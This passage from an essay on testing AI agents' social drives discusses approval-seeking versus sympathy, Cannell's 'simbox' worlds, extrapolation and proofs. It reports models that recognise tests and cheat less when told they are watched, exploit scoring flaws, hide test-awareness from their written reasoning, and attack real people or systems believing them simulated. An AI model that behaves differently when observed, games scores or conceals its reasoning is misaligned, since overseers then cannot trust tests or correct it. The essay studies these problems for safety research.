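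This is one person's account of his own motives, but it suggests a test that needs no unusual power. A simulated agent could deal with one partner who doesn't mind lies and another who resents unwelcome truths. If lying brings a small gain, an agent that avoids disapproval should lie to both, and one that takes pride in honesty should lie to neither. The test would not show whether that pride would last through years without real approval, which is the pessimist's main doubt.

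Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind are robust to extreme imbalances of power, but only if they develop in a certain way. He is most hopeful about pride that grows out of a desire unrelated to approval. For example, someone who loves wine comes to admire other wine lovers and then takes pride in being a connoisseur. An AI that dislikes confusion might similarly come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. If the AI instead starts by wanting particular people's approval, Byrnes expects it to learn to lie to get it. He is unsure how the first process works in detail.

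If he is right, two agents with the same Approval Reward could behave differently once they had extreme power because one of them also dislikes confusion. An experimenter who compared only their social drives would miss the cause.

### What else a small simulation leaves out

Byrnes also warns that human social drives have always acted together with a human body, culture and pace of life, so the same drives may produce different behaviour in a machine. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a drive that works in children would work in an AI.

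A partner's body matters because, in Byrnes's theory, innate detectors help determine whom a person cares about. If every partner in a simulation has the same kind of body, a drive that responds to anyone in need produces the same behaviour as one that responds only to that kind of body. The two drives produce different behaviour when the agent meets a human being or a teddy bear. Byrnes worries both that an AI might be indifferent to people and that it might spend resources on the welfare of toys.

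An agent's thinking speed matters because rewards lose value with delay. Suppose an agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 for each step of its own thinking and takes 1,000 steps in the time a person takes to smile. The smile is worth about 0.00004 times as much as an immediate one. The same approval drive could therefore strongly influence an agent that thinks at human speed and have almost no effect on a much faster one.

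Other differences are hard to see in small populations. In a group of five, a helper that cheats a partner will soon meet that partner again, but in a city it can move on to strangers. A helper that wants a lasting good reputation and one that wants to please whoever is present may therefore behave alike in the group but differently in the city.

Slow effects can become large over long periods. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AI that wants to maximise pleasure but also respects social norms, so it gradually shifts them. The optimist thinks that an AI with foresight would notice the pattern and object. A short test could not settle this, because if the AI moved a norm 0.1% of the remaining distance each month, the norm would have moved about 1% of the way after a year and 70% after a century.

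Short tests can miss failures that appear over long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work. Staff saw failures that the pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. The remedy was practical, but people had to use the model before they knew what to test for.

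Rare events cause a similar problem. If two drives lead to different behaviour in one situation per million, 100,000 random trials have about a 10% chance of including one. A billion real uses would include about 1,000. The search methods described earlier can find rare cases faster, but only among the cases the generator can produce.

### Agents that recognise a test

A capable agent may also behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which examines AI models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people catch a misbehaving model had weakened. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some had weakened faster than the institute expected.

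According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. The 96% figure does not show how well Mythos can tell tests from real use, because Mythos might consider the question just as often in real use. It also does not show how often considering the question changed what Mythos did.

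cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness of a test from invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not one believes it is a test. An agent that recognised every test but was perfectly invariant would cause the experimenter no trouble. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much these choices changed, or in which direction.

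*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured such a change between two model versions. The models worked on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs the prompt opened by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses one environment. Fable 5.2 still exploited accidental scoring flaws in a separate programming task, so its good results on purpose-built traps may partly reflect its ability to spot them.

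A good test can become almost useless if the agent recognises it as a test. In an invented example, a sympathetic agent helps on 95% of trials whether or not it recognises a test, while an approval-driven agent helps on 95% when it recognises a test and 50% when it does not. If an approval-driven agent would never recognise a test, the experimenter needs about nine trials with a sympathetic agent to bring the expected odds for sympathy to 100 to 1. If it would recognise 19 tests out of 20, the experimenter needs about 1,100.

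Bad behaviour in tests is still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

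An agent can also wrongly believe that it is in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which evaluators had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, where they broke into real systems. An experimenter who tells an agent that it is in a simulation may learn how it treats people it believes are unreal, which may differ from how it treats people it believes are real.

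### Worlds with no outside

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes a way to test agents without their recognizing the test. A "simbox" is a closed simulated world in which agents with brain-like learning algorithms grow up, cooperate and compete. The agents have no concept of computers or simulations and no reason to suspect that anything exists outside their world. Human judges score how well each agent serves the others' interests, but the scores never enter the simulation, so the agents cannot learn to please the judges.

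Cannell would keep the worlds at a low level of technology and use magic to stand in for later inventions. Figuring out how spells work would test an agent's ability to innovate, and particular spells could represent nuclear weapons or mind uploading. In the final scene, one agent gains decisive power and must either sacrifice its own life to revive and permanently empower all the other agents, or rule forever to their detriment. The experimenters could then copy the other agents out and ask which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

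This scene is meant to raise p above the threshold inside a simulation. An agent that had helped others only to win their admiration would now have enough power not to need their consent. Cannell thinks this could require as little as one additional training run, because developers need many experimental runs anyway and could do them in the simbox.

An agent that believes in divine judgement after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so its kindness doesn't show whether it cares about others. Cannell notes that human societies have repeatedly developed such beliefs. He would design simulated worlds without them, or with gods who judge people by arbitrary rules unrelated to altruism.

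It is harder to keep very capable agents from knowing that they are in a simulation. *Distinguishing test from training* grants that one could in principle keep a superintelligence unsure whether its world is real. The experimenters would have to intercept every attempt it made to check the size of its world and fake the result, perhaps by inserting false memories, and the superintelligence would still have defences. Cannell's agents reach only about human level, or slightly more in some respects. Today's language models are poor candidates for a simbox because they have learned about computers and AI tests from their training text.

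An agent kept ignorant for the test also differs from the one that would be useful. Cannell tests a mind's design more than an individual mind, and a developer would later train the same design on modern human knowledge. That second agent might treat people differently because of its upbringing, for the reasons Byrnes gives about body, culture and pace. Limited hardware widens the gap. Cannell estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents shared most of their memories and skills. He suggests spreading these near-copies over many worlds, but that would still test few independent minds.

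### Where Byrnes disagrees

Byrnes shares Cannell's aim of writing human social instincts into an AI, but in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* he is less confident that the work is nearly done. He guesses there might be about 30 separate innate social reactions, whereas Cannell might expect about five. Cannell replies that much of the remaining research is working out these mechanisms and testing and improving them in simulated worlds.

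Byrnes thinks that training a brain-like learner with 1,000 different reward functions could produce 1,000 agents with wildly different desires, and that these agents might all act alike for a while. Staying alive, making allies and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal, so watching agents do these things in any boxed test reveals little about which goal they have.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree most sharply over empowerment, meaning a person's ability to achieve whatever they may later want. Cannell proposes that an AI should maximise human empowerment, because human values are hard to specify. Byrnes objects that a powerful AI would find cases where the two conflict. For instance, automated contracts might coordinate people better than trust and friendship do. An AI that maximised only empowerment could then replace those feelings with contracts.

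In a low-tech simbox, such contracts do not exist and friendship is one of the best sources of help. An agent that values friendship for its own sake and one that values empowerment would both encourage friendship. The designers could add a spell that enforces every promise, which might make the two agents behave differently. But the designers would know to add the spell only because Byrnes had already thought of the contracts.

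Cannell replies that the AI would also learn people's short-term values directly, and would have a conservative idea of humanity that discouraged it from changing people much. These safeguards would answer the objection if they kept working after the new technology arrived, but a successful test in a world without the contracts would be only weak evidence of that.

### Giving a weak agent the missing power

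Cannell's final scene uses a technique that experimenters can also use in much smaller worlds. A programmer could make the simulated observer admire the agent half the time when it presses a button. Manipulation is then worth 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3 to the approval-driven agent, so it presses the button. The button also distinguishes an agent that wants any admiration from one that wants admiration only from people who know the facts. With a language model, the experimenter could instead use invented documents, like those of Højmark and colleagues, to make the model believe it has this power.

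The method assumes that a weak agent would use the power as a strong one would. If the admiration comes long after the button is pressed, a short-sighted agent will leave the button alone and may look principled. The agent also has to understand what the button does without recognising it as a trap. The programmer has to think of the right power too, because a button for winning admiration would not reveal what an agent would do with the ability to alter human desires.

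### Extrapolating from weaker agents

Another option is to test agents at several levels of capability and project the trend. Cannell calls for "alignment scaling theories" of this kind. He expects scores to fluctuate as agents develop, since an altruistic adult may once have been a selfish child.

With perfect planners, the trend is useless in the original example, because an approval-driven agent manipulates in 0% of trials at every p below 0.3 and in 100% above it. A noisy agent gives some warning. Suppose choices are noisy in the way Cao and colleagues assume, with randomness λ = 0.5. A sympathetic agent that values helping at 1 and manipulation at −2 then manipulates by mistake in about 0.2% of trials, whatever p is. The table shows what an approval-driven agent does, first with constant randomness and then with randomness that falls as the agent becomes more skilled.

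| Chance that manipulation works | Manipulates, λ stays at 0.5 | Manipulates, λ falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.8% | 1.8% (λ = 0.5) |
| 0.20 | 11.9% | 1.8% (λ = 0.25) |
| 0.28 | 40.1% | 1.8% (λ = 0.05) |
| 0.32 | 59.9% | 98.2% (λ = 0.05) |

In the first case, the experimenter can detect the danger in advance. When p is 0.20, about 13 trials with the approval-driven agent would bring the expected odds against sympathy to 100 to 1. In the second case, the agent manipulates at the same low rate in three successive tests, then almost every time in the fourth. Extrapolation therefore has to assume that the reward stays the same and that the experimenter knows how both skill and randomness will change.

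Recent models have changed abruptly in relevant ways. peralice published a post about models that often kept cheating even when the test was obvious, then reported four days later that Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about a test. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that the previous record was a problem that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it to about 40 minutes.

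### Inspecting internal mechanisms

An experimenter can also look for the difference before it affects behaviour. Many learning agents contain a network that estimates how good each situation is. The experimenter could show this network two scenes, even if the agent can't bring about either one. In the first, the partner is grateful for a real rescue, and in the second, the agent has tricked the partner into gratitude. If the network rates the two scenes equally, the agent may turn to manipulation once that becomes easy.

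This assumes that the network's ratings of unfamiliar scenes will still guide the agent after it gains power. A weak agent may have no concept of deception yet, in which case equal ratings could mean that it cannot tell the scenes apart. Further learning could also change the ratings, so the experimenter would have to repeat the inspection as the agent developed.

Reading what an agent writes about its reasons is easier but less reliable. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that internal inspection revealed a Mythos model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning either in its written reasoning. Byrnes supports listening to an AI's inner monologue, but notes that his own includes invented terms that only he understands, and that he uses the same words for very different thoughts. Internal readings can catch some of what the monologue leaves out if researchers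 have correctly identified what the measured activity represents.

### Proving a bound

A proof can cover situations that nobody has tested if its assumptions hold there. In the example, let G be the most approval that manipulation can bring, C the least effort it takes and H the approval from helping. An approval-driven agent that maximises its expected reward has no reason to manipulate as long as

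p ≤ (C + H) / G.

With the original values, the limit is 3/10, or 30%. If manipulation could bring 300 units of approval, the limit would fall to 1%. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AI that alters human brains so that people can feel more admiration. Nobody knows how large G could then become, so the proof would not guarantee a useful limit on p.

Statistical bounds need assumptions as well. If an agent passes 100,000 independent trials without a failure, the experimenter can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A billion uses could still produce up to 30,000 failures. The bound applies only if the real situations resemble the trials and the agent behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful for an agent that recognises tests. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the Code of Practice for AI developers requires safety margins that allow for uncertainty and for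 changes in a system's risks. To choose a margin, a developer needs some limit on how far the agent's options could expand, and cannot get one from tests on a weaker agent.
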